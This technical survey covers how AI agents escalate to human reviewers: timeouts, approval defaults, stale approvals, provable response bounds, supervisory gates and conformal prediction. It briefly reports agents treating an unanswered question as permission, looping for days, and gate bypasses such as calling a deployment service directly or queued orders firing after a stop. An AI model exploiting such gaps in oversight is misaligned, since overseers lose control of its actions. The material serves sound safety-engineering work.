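| Proceed | Low-risk actions where delay is costly, and emergency measures authorised in advance | Perhaps nobody saw the question |
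| Ask someone else | Decisions that can wait and that a second person has the authority to make | The second person may also be away |
| Act, and let a person undo it | Changes to drafts, settings and files with saved earlier versions | Others may rely on the result before anyone reverses it |
| Move to a safe state | Moving machines and half-finished transfers | Getting there can be dangerous |
| Continue only with reversible work | Long tasks with many independent parts | Later work may depend on the answer |

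The comparison doesn't help if the doubt is about authority. If nobody in finance replies, the sales manager has no more right to delete finance's records than before. The agent can ask someone else in finance or leave the records alone. But if the company has decided in advance that the agent may disconnect the server when nobody responds within five minutes, that decision gives the agent permission, so it doesn't have to treat silence as consent.

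An agent that can ask a second person still needs a default for when neither person answers. If two reviewers each have an 80% chance of answering in time and their absences are independent, the chance that at least one answers is 96%, but it may be little more than 80% if both sleep at the same hours. The second reviewer must also be able to answer without waiting for the agent. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for teams of AI agents, checks for such circular waiting before an agent starts to wait. When a wait expires, the design sends the question to the agent's superior and keeps it marked as unresolved.

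Being able to undo an action helps only if someone does so before the effects spread. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, documentation for an industrial agent platform, suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the platform will act on the result in the meantime. A customer, for example, can act on an email as soon as it arrives.

The agent can use the waiting time for reversible work. In the model of Wang and colleagues, it can also keep searching for the answer and withdraws the question if it succeeds first, which spares the reviewer an unnecessary decision. It is hard to tell which work doesn't depend on the answer. If the agent writes a report on the assumption that finance will approve the deletions, it has to rewrite the report if finance refuses.

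### When stopping does harm

Blocking an action because nobody has answered can also cause harm. In one HiveMQ example, an agent asks for approval to stop a production line because its products have failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the platform rejects the request. The action has failed closed, since the platform blocked it, but the line keeps making products that may be faulty. Stopping the line could also be expensive or dangerous, so the right default depends on the factory, and a general rule to block unapproved actions can't determine it.

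Stopping partway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving customers from an old billing system to a new one. It creates 5,000 accounts in the new system, finds a problem and pauses for approval before closing the old accounts. If both systems send invoices that night, 5,000 customers receive two bills. If the agent instead moved customers one at a time, closing each old account before opening the next new one, at most one customer would be billed twice. The agent needs a defined safe state before it asks for approval, and it may have to finish or reverse a step to reach that state.

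*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within a lane must do when its driver does not take over. The system may operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When it needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, a request to take over the driving. While it waits, it keeps driving and may slow down, but it may not normally stop. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

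The manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which could be the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, its own lane. Stopping in a motorway lane is not very safe, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre. How much autonomy the car gets therefore depends partly on how safely it can stop without the driver.

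The ten seconds are a minimum for the driver's benefit, and the regulation sets no single maximum wait. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit where automated driving has to end, the car must issue the demand early enough for the manoeuvre to stop it before the event, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². If it keeps its speed while it waits, the demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

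The system also has to check beforehand that someone is there to answer. It treats the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, have confirmed it in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. Few office agents check whether their reviewer is present, but *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a design for scientific agents that records whether anyone is waiting on a paused task. If nobody is, the agent can stop spending money instead of waiting forever.

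A drone that loses its radio link can't get instructions, and it can't hover for long. A common procedure for small drones is to wait a short, preset time for the signal to return, climb to a height meant to clear obstacles, fly back to the launch point and land. If the drone has also lost its satellite positioning, it usually lands where it is. The operator chooses the height and the landing place before take-off, when nobody knows exactly where the link will fail. A height that clears the trees near the launch point may not clear a mast on the way back, and if the drone took off from a moving boat, the launch point may be open water by the time the drone returns.

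### Timeout settings on agent platforms

Developers of agent software disagree about what an agent should do when nobody answers. On HiveMQ's platform, a new agent asks for approval only if someone configures it to. If nobody answers within five minutes, its default is to act as though a person had approved. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, where a person has a limited time to object before the system acts. For high-impact actions, HiveMQ recommends treating a timeout as a rejection. For hours when no staff are present, it suggests alerting someone on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or letting the agent continue after a short timeout for actions where that is acceptable.

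Agno's *Timeout* documents the opposite choice in a framework for building agents. Agno sets no deadline by default. If the developer adds one and it expires, Agno cancels the whole workflow unless the developer has chosen to approve or skip the step instead. The documentation recommends approving low-risk actions where delay would cause problems, skipping optional steps, and cancelling where going ahead without review is unacceptable. Agno has no background timer, so it applies the timeout action only when the program next tries to continue the workflow. A task with a two-minute limit can therefore stay paused all weekend. To enforce the deadline on time, the developer has to add a separate timer.

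AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval without a timeout among common mistakes, because agents stall when reviewers are away. It recommends passing the question to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. In an example from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an expense claim waits for up to seven days, with a reminder after four hours and a message to a manager after 24. If nobody has decided by then, the workflow ends with an error and the agent doesn't process the claim. A seven-day wait is reasonable for an expense claim but would be useless for the server with an intruder.

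Claude Code has used both approaches. According to nocode.tech, version 2.1.198 carried on if the user left a multiple-choice question unanswered for 60 seconds. If the user had answered only part of the question, Claude Code submitted that part with the model's guesses for the rest. Requests for permission to use a tool had no timer. But some users had turned those requests off or approved certain commands in advance, so for them the multiple-choice question was the last chance to stop an action.

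Anthropic then changed the default so that questions wait for an answer. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, explains that users can still set a time limit, such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. When the limit expires, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog, which may be the model's suggestion or one the user had highlighted while still deciding. In scripted runs, where there may be nobody to ask, Anthropic's default is to deny any action that needs approval unless the developer has provided a rule or program that approves it.

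The agent also needs to know when an answer came from a timer. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported, in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, that unanswered questions sometimes came back to the agent after anywhere from about 44 seconds to about three hours, with the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". A deliberate skip produces the same message, so the agent could not tell the two apart and treated the lack of a reply as permission to continue. This is one user's account. Software should record an expired question as expired, as AutoSwarm does, and never as an answer.

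### Answers that arrive late

An answer may arrive after the default has taken effect. If the gate has blocked a deletion and notified everyone that the records will stay, a late "yes" should normally count as a new request, because other people may have acted on the notice. A late "no" to an action that has already gone ahead needs attention at once, because someone may still be able to reverse the action or limit the damage. UN Regulation 157 lets the driver take over even after the minimum risk manoeuvre has begun, but if the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the system must first confirm that the driver is attentive. Once the car has stopped, it can't move off without manual input, and the driver can't switch automated driving back on until the next engine start.

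If the answer and the deadline arrive at almost the same time, the software must let only one of them take effect. Otherwise it might report that a request has expired and carry it out anyway. Overslash, a service that handles approvals for agents, solves a related problem. Once someone has approved an action, either the service or the agent can start it, but only one can claim it, so the action never runs twice.

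An answer can also meet the deadline but be out of date. Suppose the database agent asks at 10:00 am whether it may delete the 300 inactive records. At noon, one of those customers places an order. At 1:30 pm, the finance officer reads the list from that morning and approves the deletion. The approval is within the four-hour limit, but one of the records is no longer inactive.

Some common safeguards solve only part of this problem. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the exact action when it asks for approval and runs that action once it is approved. This prevents the agent from changing the command after the reviewer has seen it, but the approved command runs even if circumstances have changed since the request. In *Research-Native by Construction*, the software rejects an answer if the available choices have changed since it asked. In the database example, the choices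 would still be to delete or to keep, so the noon order would not invalidate the approval. On Overslash, an approved action lapses if nobody runs it within 15 minutes, which limits the delay after the approval but not the three and a half hours before it.

*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) sets out what a complete safeguard requires. In the paper's main example, an agent may write to a file only if nobody has locked it and the agent's storage quota has room. The system checks, finds the file unlocked and records its permission. Before the agent writes, another agent locks the file. The first agent then writes to the locked file, because the system acts on the recorded permission, which was correct at the time of the check but is now out of date.

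Fernandez calls a system atomic if it checks that an action is permissible and carries it out in a single step that nothing can interrupt, and split if something else can happen between the check and the action. Fernandez proves that for any split system, some sequence of events leads it to carry out an action that is not permissible in the current state, and that an atomic system never does so. A better policy doesn't help, because the policy was already right about the state it examined. Checking again just before acting shortens the gap but doesn't close it, since the second check and the action are still separate steps.

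Escalation moves this requirement to the moment of approval. If the system asks in state *s* and the reviewer approves later, in state *s*ₜ, the action takes effect in *s*ₜ, so the value that matters is Adm(*s*ₜ, *a*), not the result of the original check. Fernandez shows that escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the system evaluates Adm(*s*ₜ, *a*) and carries out the action as one indivisible step. This holds whether the reviewer is a person or another program.

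The proof assumes that whether an action is permissible depends on something others can change at any point between the check and the action. It also assumes that the system can't prevent or delay these changes and that the check can't predict them. Finally, it needs at least one action that is permissible in some state until an outside change makes it impermissible. The assumptions as written don't quite guarantee that such an action exists, but the file example includes one. The theorem doesn't apply to atomic systems, in which nothing else can happen between the check and the action. A system that locks the file throughout that interval counts as atomic. Given these assumptions, the result is not surprising, and programmers have long known the two-step version of the problem. Adding escalation matters in practice because people are much slower than software. If a conflicting change happens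 once a day on average, the chance of one is about one in 1.7 million during a 50-millisecond gap and 15% during a four-hour gap.

A person can't read 300 records within a single database transaction, but the gate can attach conditions to the approval and test them when it acts. For example, each record can have a version number that goes up whenever the record changes. The finance officer approves the deletion of particular versions, and the database then checks each version number and deletes the record in one transaction. If a customer has placed an order since the officer's list was made, the version number no longer matches, so the gate keeps that record and requests approval again. The company could instead lock all 300 records while it waits. That would keep the approval valid, but nobody could update those records for up to four hours, which would make the delay more harmful.

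The version check catches only changes that someone has entered. If a customer has reopened a dispute by phone and nobody has recorded the call, the deletion goes ahead. The check also requires the condition and the action to be in the same database. If the action is a payment through a bank, it normally can't share a transaction with a condition in the company's database, so the facts can still change just before the money moves. Some outside systems prevent this by offering a hold, as an airline does when it reserves a fare while someone decides.

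## Can it be proved that an agent will stop or reach a human within a set time?

Once an escalation rule has a deadline and a default, its designer can try to prove that whenever the trigger fires, either a human will have decided or the system will be in a safe state within a time *T*. This guarantee is a bounded response, as defined earlier. The proof takes one line of arithmetic for a small system, and software can check larger ones. Making a real system match the proof's assumptions is harder.

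The guarantee must allow the agent to stop instead of reaching a human, because no design can make a reviewer answer. If nobody answers, the agent enters its safe state, much as a car under UN Regulation 157 brings itself to a standstill when its driver doesn't respond. A system can therefore meet the guarantee even if it sends every question to a mailbox nobody reads.

### The promise in timed logic

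Metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about events in time, expresses the promise as

□(*trigger* → ◇[0, *T*] (*decided* ∨ *safe*)).

The words in italics are statements that are true or false at each moment. The box □ means "at every moment of the run", the arrow → means "if … then", and the diamond ◇ means "at some moment from now on". The interval [0, *T*] limits that moment to the next *T* seconds. The symbol ∨ means "or" and allows both to be true. A system satisfies the formula only if all its possible runs do.

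With a time limit of *T* seconds, the guarantee that an agent will stop or reach a human is a safety property, because a log of the *T* seconds after the trigger is enough to detect a violation.

A system could satisfy the formula by entering the safe state, then leave it a second later and carry on with the doubtful action. The designer can prevent this by replacing *safe* with (*safe* W *decided*). W means "weak until", so the system must stay in the safe state until a human decides, or forever if nobody does.

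### Adding up the bound

If an agent retries before asking a human for help, the bound *T* includes the retries only if it is measured from when the problem arises, not from when the retries run out. The table describes such an agent as a machine with five states.

| State | What happens | Longest stay | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent acts and a monitor checks it | 5 s after a problem arises | Retrying |
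| Retrying | The agent makes up to three attempts of 30 s each | 90 s | Waiting |
| Waiting | The gate holds the action and a reviewer has the question | 10 minutes | Whatever the reviewer decides, or falling back if nobody answers |
| Falling back | A script finishes or reverses any half-done step | 15 s | Stopped |
| Stopped | The system stays in its safe state | No limit | Working, if a human restarts it |

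Let *d* be the detection time, *n* the number of retries, *r* the length of each, *w* the wait and *f* the fallback time. If every stage takes as long as it can and nobody answers, then

*T* = *d* + *nr* + *w* + *f* = 5 + 3 × 30 + 600 + 15 = 710 seconds,

or 11 minutes and 50 seconds. The proof rests on two facts about the machine. Every state on the way to an outcome has a longest stay, and no arrow leads back to an earlier state before the run reaches an outcome. Each run therefore passes through each state at most once, and an early answer only shortens the total.

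Waiting for the reviewer accounts for 85% of the 710 seconds, so faster detection would hardly lower the bound. A two-minute bound would leave the reviewer only 10 seconds to respond, so the designer would have to cut some retries or not ask the reviewer at all.

The bound can also be much shorter than the sum. If the held action is a deletion and nothing is half done, the system is already safe when it starts to wait, which it does within 95 seconds. The full 710 seconds applies to tasks that are unfinished while they wait, such as a transfer between two billing systems, and need the fallback to clean up.

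### A loop that destroys the bound

A designer will probably add an arrow from retrying back to working, because asking a reviewer about a problem that a retry has solved would waste the reviewer's time. The formula then needs a third acceptable outcome, *resolved*. The bound may no longer hold if the return to working also resets the retry counter.

Suppose a retry passes the check but leaves the cause in place, and the problem soon returns. Each round takes up to 35 seconds, 5 to detect the problem and 30 to retry, and the counter never gets past one. A hundred rounds can take almost an hour, and nothing limits the number of rounds. If *resolved* means only that a check has passed, the formula holds in every round, even though no human ever hears of the problem. The formula fails for every finite *T* if *resolved* means that the cause is gone. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín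 and Chaudhary, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents entered loops that lasted nine days.

A cumulative retry budget restores the bound. If the agent has three retries for the whole task and the count never resets, at most three rounds can end in a return to work, and the fourth problem goes straight to the reviewer. Even if every round uses one retry, the total time in trouble is at most 4 × 5 + 3 × 30 + 600 + 15 = 725 seconds. This bound doesn't limit the healthy work between rounds, which may last for hours.

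Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, includes such a budget in a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for what an agent may do as evidence about its work changes. Each action the agent attempts has its own budget. Each retry or switch to another component uses up part of it, and when none is left the agent can only escalate, hold in a safe state or stop. If the agent could abandon the action and start a nearly identical one with a full budget, it could still loop indefinitely, so the task as a whole needs a limit too. A reviewer can also cause a loop by repeatedly returning the proposal for changes.

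### Checking every possible run

A reader can check five states by eye, but when several agents, reviewers and timers run at once, events can occur in too many orders to check that way. Engineers then use a program called a model checker to examine every possible order.

For systems with deadlines, the usual model is the timed automaton, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. It is a state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition between states can have a condition, such as "only when the clock reads 600", and can reset a clock to zero. A state can limit how long the system stays in it. Clocks can take infinitely many values, but Alur and Dill showed that these fall into finitely many groups whose members behave alike, so a finite search covers every run. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks, which limits the size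 of system a checker can handle.

To test the 710-second bound, the designer adds a clock that starts at zero when a problem arises. The checker then searches for any reachable state in which the clock is past 710 seconds and the run has not reached an outcome. If it finds one, it can return the sequence of events that led there. If the design is the version with the resetting counter, and *resolved* is defined to require that the cause is gone, the checker would return a run with enough rounds to pass the limit.

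The model has to force the system to act by the deadline, not just allow it to. If an arrow only permits the system to leave the waiting state at 600 seconds, the system may stay there. *UPPAAi* (2026), which connects an AI assistant to the model checker UPPAAL, gives a box-sorting example. The property that every box is eventually sorted failed only because the model let one component, the guard, stay idle.

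These proofs don't require a model of how the agent thinks, because the designer can let the simulated agent propose any action at any moment. A proof that succeeds under that assumption holds whether the agent is competent or broken.

Petri nets, which date from the 1960s, are another way to model the same system. A net has places that hold marks, and transitions that remove marks from some places and add marks to others. To model the cumulative budget, the designer puts three marks in a "retries left" place, makes each retry use one, and includes no transition that puts one back. Ink & Switch, in a notebook for the British research programme Safeguarded AI, explains that a plain net records what can happen and in what order, but not how long anything takes. It can show that a system gets stuck, but not whether a tanker arrives before the tank runs dry.

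A net can model time with random delays or maximum delays, but only maximum delays can guarantee that a deadline is met. In the stochastic nets that Ink & Switch describes, each transition happens after a random delay. If a reviewer's response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes, there is a 37% chance of no answer after ten minutes and a 0.25% chance after an hour. The chance never reaches zero, so such a net can give only the probability of meeting a deadline. A timed net that sets a maximum delay for each transition can give an absolute bound, but only for transitions that the designer can force, such as a timeout.

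*Intelligence as Managed Autonomy* uses a timed Petri net for a model named SMARt, in which an agent moves between four states (Stable, Meta-cognitive, Assisted and Regulated). The agent is meant to notice when its reasoning becomes unreliable, suspend it, try to recover, and finally give up control. The paper claims bounded properties for this system and says that the architecture can make escalation mandatory "under specified conditions". Its safety claim assumes that the set of triggers is complete and sound by the paper's criteria. The triggers are also meant to adapt as the agent's scope grows, so someone would have to show again after each change that they meet those criteria.

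Ramaswamy and Wang use the SMARt states in the control system they tested on simulated robot arms. They report proofs of "eventual stabilization" for a single agent and that the set of fallbacks is complete. Eventual stabilization is a weaker guarantee than a bounded response because it sets no time limit.

### Events that a gate cannot prevent

A gate can block an action that an agent proposes, but it can't block a human's decision, a tool's result or a power cut. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, divides events into those that a supervisor, such as a gate, can prevent and those it can't. Designers can use the theory to work out which actions the supervisor must block so that no sequence of unpreventable events can lead to a forbidden state.

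Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply this theory to language-model agents. Their harness is a gate that records what has happened so far in a Petri net. It carries out a proposed action only if the action matches a transition in the net, its details pass a separate check, the marks the transition needs are present, and the supervisor permits it.

An approval in this net is a mark that the action uses up. If the net starts without approvals, then after any sequence of events

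unused approvals = approvals given − actions carried out ≥ 0,

so the agent can never carry out more actions than humans have approved. An ordinary "approved" flag gives no such guarantee, because the agent can use it twice.

The procedure for building the supervisor starts with every state that isn't forbidden. It then removes each state from which an unpreventable event could lead outside the remaining set, and each state from which the run could no longer reach an acceptable end without leaving that set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. A safe supervisor that always leaves a way to finish exists if and only if the starting state remains. Gu and Zhu count both handing the task to a human and stopping without acting as acceptable ends.

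The main example is an agent that releases software. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and a release must never go live during a freeze. In one version of the system, the deployment machinery completes a release by itself once the agent has started it. If an incident happens before the release is complete, the gate can't stop the release from going live during the freeze. The procedure therefore removes every state with a release in progress, so no safe supervisor can ever let the agent deploy anything. If the gate also can't prevent the human from approving a release, no safe supervisor can guarantee a way to finish, because the system may end up with an approval it can never use.

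Gu and Zhu solved this by splitting the release into two steps. The machinery first prepares the release, and the agent then needs the gate's permission to publish it. All 30 states that aren't forbidden then become safe, and the agent can deploy. A designer may therefore have to change the action itself before any rule for stopping it can work.

A supervisor that forbids as few steps as possible can also end up refusing more often. In another of their examples, an agent can go straight to its goal or enter a harmless state in which a forbidden step is available. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter that state, then refuses the forbidden step every time the agent proposes it. Suppose the agent tries to enter half the time and, once there, proposes the forbidden step 99% of the time. By Gu and Zhu's formula, it needs an average of 51 calls to the model to finish under this supervisor,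 but only two under a stricter one that refuses entry. With a budget of ten calls, 46% of runs would use up the budget under the permissive supervisor and 0.1% under the stricter one. If the agent asks a human for help when its budget runs out, the stricter supervisor leads to far fewer interruptions.

Their guarantee has no deadline because they model the order of events but not the timing. The agent always has a way to finish, but it may never take it if it keeps repeating a refused request. A bound in seconds requires a model that includes a clock. Timed versions of supervisory control add one by treating each tick as an event and specifying which actions the supervisor can force before the next tick.

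### Switching to a simpler controller

Sometimes a system has to act to become safe, and the agent that caused the problem may be the wrong one to do it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s for machines whose best controller is too complex to verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine, while a small verified program monitors it and switches control to a simple verified controller before the machine reaches a state the simple one couldn't recover from. This general approach is called runtime assurance.

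The switch must come early enough that the simple controller can still reach safety from any condition the complex controller could cause before the next check. Suppose an agent is moving customers between billing systems, and a short script can reverse a half-finished transfer in half a second. If the fallback has 15 seconds, the script can reverse 30 transfers. If the agent can start ten more between checks, the switch must come when 20 are open. The 15 seconds in the bound therefore limit how much unfinished work the gate may allow. The script can be simple enough to verify because it doesn't have to perform the task.

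Zabolotnii's contracts extend runtime assurance to human review. An action goes ahead only if it passes every mandatory check, including checks on permissions, how recent the information is and the state of the review queue. An unknown result counts as a failure. Before requesting a review, the system checks that a qualified reviewer can answer within the deadline. If not, it holds the action or stops without waiting for the deadline. If a required review misses its deadline, the system must never treat the lack of a response as approval.

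The tests of this design are small. On 18 sequences of events that Zabolotnii wrote by hand, the full contract gave the required result in all 18, while a version that assumed a reviewer was always available gave it in 16. In a later test with 72 attempted actions, the contract matched all the labels that two AI judges had assigned, but so did a separately written system without the contract. No action in the later test had to wait because a reviewer was unavailable, so that test didn't cover the part of the contract that matters most for a time limit.

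Marín and Chaudhary's governing program watches an agent's behaviour and can leave the agent's limits as they are, tighten them, or choose STOP. Because STOP is always permitted, the program always has a move available. They prove that from any starting point some sequence of permitted moves keeps the system either within its limits or stopped.

They call this theorem "deliberately weak" because it doesn't guarantee that the system can avoid STOP. They don't model what happens after STOP, except that humans take over the recovery. The theorem also counts every stopped state as acceptable by definition, so it would hold even for an agent that stops with thousands of customers active in two billing systems. The designer still has to show separately that stopping is safe. The program can only tighten the limits, so a human has to loosen them whenever it has tightened them too far.

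### What the proofs assume

A proof of the 710-second bound doesn't require trusting the agent, but it relies on five assumptions: the clock is independent, every action passes through a gate, actions can be interrupted, a safe state is reachable, and the trigger fires. If each assumption fails on one occasion in 1,000, the bound could fail on as many as one in 200.

A timeout like Agno's needs a separate timer, because the clock must keep running when the agent stops. A laptop that goes to sleep can also delay a deadline. An inaccurate clock matters much less. If it runs 1% slow, 710 seconds becomes about 717.

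Gu and Zhu prove that safety in their Petri net carries over to the real system under four conditions, and give examples of what goes wrong without each. The gate fails if the agent can call the deployment service directly from a command line, if the software misclassifies a command to delete the live database as one that deletes a test copy, or if nobody reports an incident that has frozen releases. When the harness receives an event that the net doesn't allow, it stops accepting actions and escalates to a human because its record may no longer match the real system, but it can't respond this way to an event that nobody reports.

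The gate also has to be in the right place. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order passes a check and then sits in a queue until another program sends it. If the only gate is before the queue, the agent could be in its "stopped" state while its queued orders still reach the market. Shajari therefore puts the check at the point where the action takes effect.

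To interrupt an action, the system has to end the action itself, not just stop waiting for it. In one *UPPAAi* session, a verification that had timed out kept running and blocked every later request, even after the user pressed stop. An action such as a bank transfer may be impossible to interrupt. The system then has to consult a human at the gate before the action starts, or the designer has to split the action, as Gu and Zhu did with the release.

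The agent must be able to reach the safe state under the conditions that cause the escalation. If it stops because the database has failed, and the fallback script needs that database to reverse a transfer, the agent won't reach the safe state within 15 seconds. Testing the fallback while the database is working wouldn't reveal this problem.

The trigger is the hardest of the five to guarantee. In one of Ink & Switch's models, a supplier sends more nitrogen each time a customer has used eight units, but nitrogen also evaporates. The counter works as designed, but it doesn't include evaporation, so the tank can run dry before the count reaches eight. The model then stays stuck forever with no order placed.

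A weighted score can let an action through even when a warning sign that should stop it is present. Zabolotnii took the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 from a vendor's example, which blocks an action if the weights of its warning signs add up to at least 0.6. No single sign can reach that total, and the rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. To block whenever any yes-or-no sign is present, a score needs a threshold no higher than its smallest weight, which is 0.25 here.

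Even a rule that blocks on any sign of a problem can miss problems that none of its detectors covers. When an AI model from another company wrote new test cases without seeing the gate, the rule let through 35 of 79 bad actions. Zabolotnii judged that some of these were flaws in the test or outside the detectors' intended scope, which left 16 misses among 62 cases. The 710-second guarantee still holds, but it gives no protection in those 16 cases because the clock never starts.

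### What undecidability rules out

In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. Several writers have applied this theorem to AI safety, and it may seem to rule out proofs like the one above.

The argument behind the theorem can be adapted to deadlines. Suppose a checker could tell, for any agent, whether it always stops or reaches a human in time. Someone could then write an agent that runs the checker on its own code before starting work. If the result is yes, the agent carries on forever after its first trigger, and if the result is no, it stops at once. Either way the result is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

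This rules out a universal checker, but not proofs about particular systems. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should therefore build the guarantee into an AI system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards, and that the system must always reach a final state in a finite number of steps. The five-state machine follows this approach. The gate, the timer and the fallback set the bound, so the agent inside the machine can be any program.

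Their earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, shows how a system can lose the guarantee of stopping even when each of its parts has it. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a limit on the number of tokens ensures that every answer ends. But an agent calls the model in a loop, which may never end even though each call does. A limit on the total number of steps in the run restores the guarantee, just as the cumulative budget does for retries. Guaranteeing a stop within a set time also requires a time limit on each step, because a single step could wait indefinitely for a website that never responds.

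Melo and colleagues also suggest penalising a model for running past its time. Whether that works would depend on what the model learns in training, whereas a counter outside the model depends only on a few lines of code. They acknowledge that a system which always halts may still be misaligned. Halting only makes it possible in principle to check the system's behaviour, and the check may be too slow to be practical, since even a model with 300-bit inputs has more possible inputs than the observable universe has atoms.

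### Agreement across a network

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved another impossibility result, about computers that must agree on a decision. If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement. This is because a crashed computer looks the same as a slow one, so the others have no way to determine whether to keep waiting.

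Suppose a reviewer approves an action on one server just as the deadline passes on another, where the gate runs. Without a limit on message delays, no design can guarantee that both servers record the same outcome within *T*. But the gate can block the action without that agreement, as long as it does so whenever no approval has arrived by the time its own clock runs out. The reviewer's screen may then show "approved" for an action that never happened, which is confusing but does no harm if the action can safely wait.

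Stopping an agent on another machine is harder, because the network may lose the order to stop. Engineers can instead use a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. If the agent's lease lasts 60 seconds and the network fails, the gate on the agent's machine blocks further actions within that time without receiving any message. To know when the agent has stopped, the central server must assume that the two clocks run at nearly the same rate, a timing assumption that the 1985 theorem doesn't allow.

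The theorem matters most when neither blocking nor proceeding is safe. Suppose a main server and a backup lose contact, and exactly one of them must process payments. If both stop, nobody gets paid, and if both continue, some people may get paid twice. A lease helps here too, because the backup can wait for the main server's lease to expire before taking over. The company must still accept up to a minute without payments and rely on the servers' clocks.

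## Can it be proved that an agent will ask when it needs to?

The 710-second bound gives no protection if the database agent is about to delete the wrong record and no trigger fires. A guarantee that covers this case has to limit how often an agent acts wrongly without asking. Statisticians derive such limits by testing a measure of doubt on past cases with known answers. Learning theorists study agents that can consult a mentor (a person or program that shows them what to do), and prove limits on the number of both mistakes and questions.

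### Conformal prediction with nine past cases

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence scores into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the database agent has to delete, archive or keep each record, and the company accepts a 20% chance that the right option is missing from the list. Staff work out the right option for nine past records. The agent's confidence in the right option for each was

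0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10.

Subtracting each number from 1 gives a score that is high when the agent had little confidence in the right option. With *N* past cases and an accepted error rate *ε*, the method takes the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*) rounded up. Here that is the eighth smallest, 0.70, or a confidence of 0.30. For each new record, the agent lists every option in which its confidence is at least 0.30.

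If the agent's confidence is 0.85 for deleting, 0.10 for archiving and 0.05 for keeping, only deleting is on the list, so the agent goes ahead. If the numbers are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, deleting and archiving are both on the list, so the agent asks.

The proof depends on where the new record's score ranks among all ten. If the new record comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The list omits the right option only if the new score is one of the two highest, which has a probability of 2/10, or 20%. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten records is equally likely.

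The agent's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated. If its confidence is a poor guide, the cut-off falls, the lists get longer and the agent asks more often. The agent can still be confidently wrong, for instance by giving the right option a confidence of 0.05 and acting on another. The method doesn't detect these errors, but it limits how often they occur.

### KnowNo: a robot that asks when several options remain

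*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot needs help. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's probability for each option serves as its confidence. If conformal prediction leaves one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a human chooses from the list, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

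Ren and colleagues calibrated the robot on 400 cases. Because those 400 might be unrepresentative by chance, they set a stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 15% this way, they have to calibrate the robot for a target of about 11%.

For tasks with several steps, calibration uses whole tasks. Each task is scored by the robot's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If this score is above the cut-off, the robot's confidence in the right option is above it at every step. The robot can therefore apply the same cut-off at each step without knowing what comes later, and the right option is on the list at every step in the promised share of tasks.

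| | Sorting food, target 75% | Kitchen tasks, target 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Decisions on which the robot asked | 58% | 67% |
| Task completed if it never asked | 38% | 51% |

The plans met both targets. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because it sometimes failed to carry out the chosen step, which the guarantee assumes it can do. In the sorting experiment, the robot needed help at least once in 92% of the 50 trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help on 86% of decisions instead of 67%.

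The guarantee covers all tasks together, including those in which a human helps. Suppose the robot asks for help in 60 of 100 tasks and fails in 15. If all 15 failures are among the 40 tasks it does alone, it fails in 37.5% of those, but the guarantee of 85% success still holds.

### Guaranteeing only the decisions an AI makes alone

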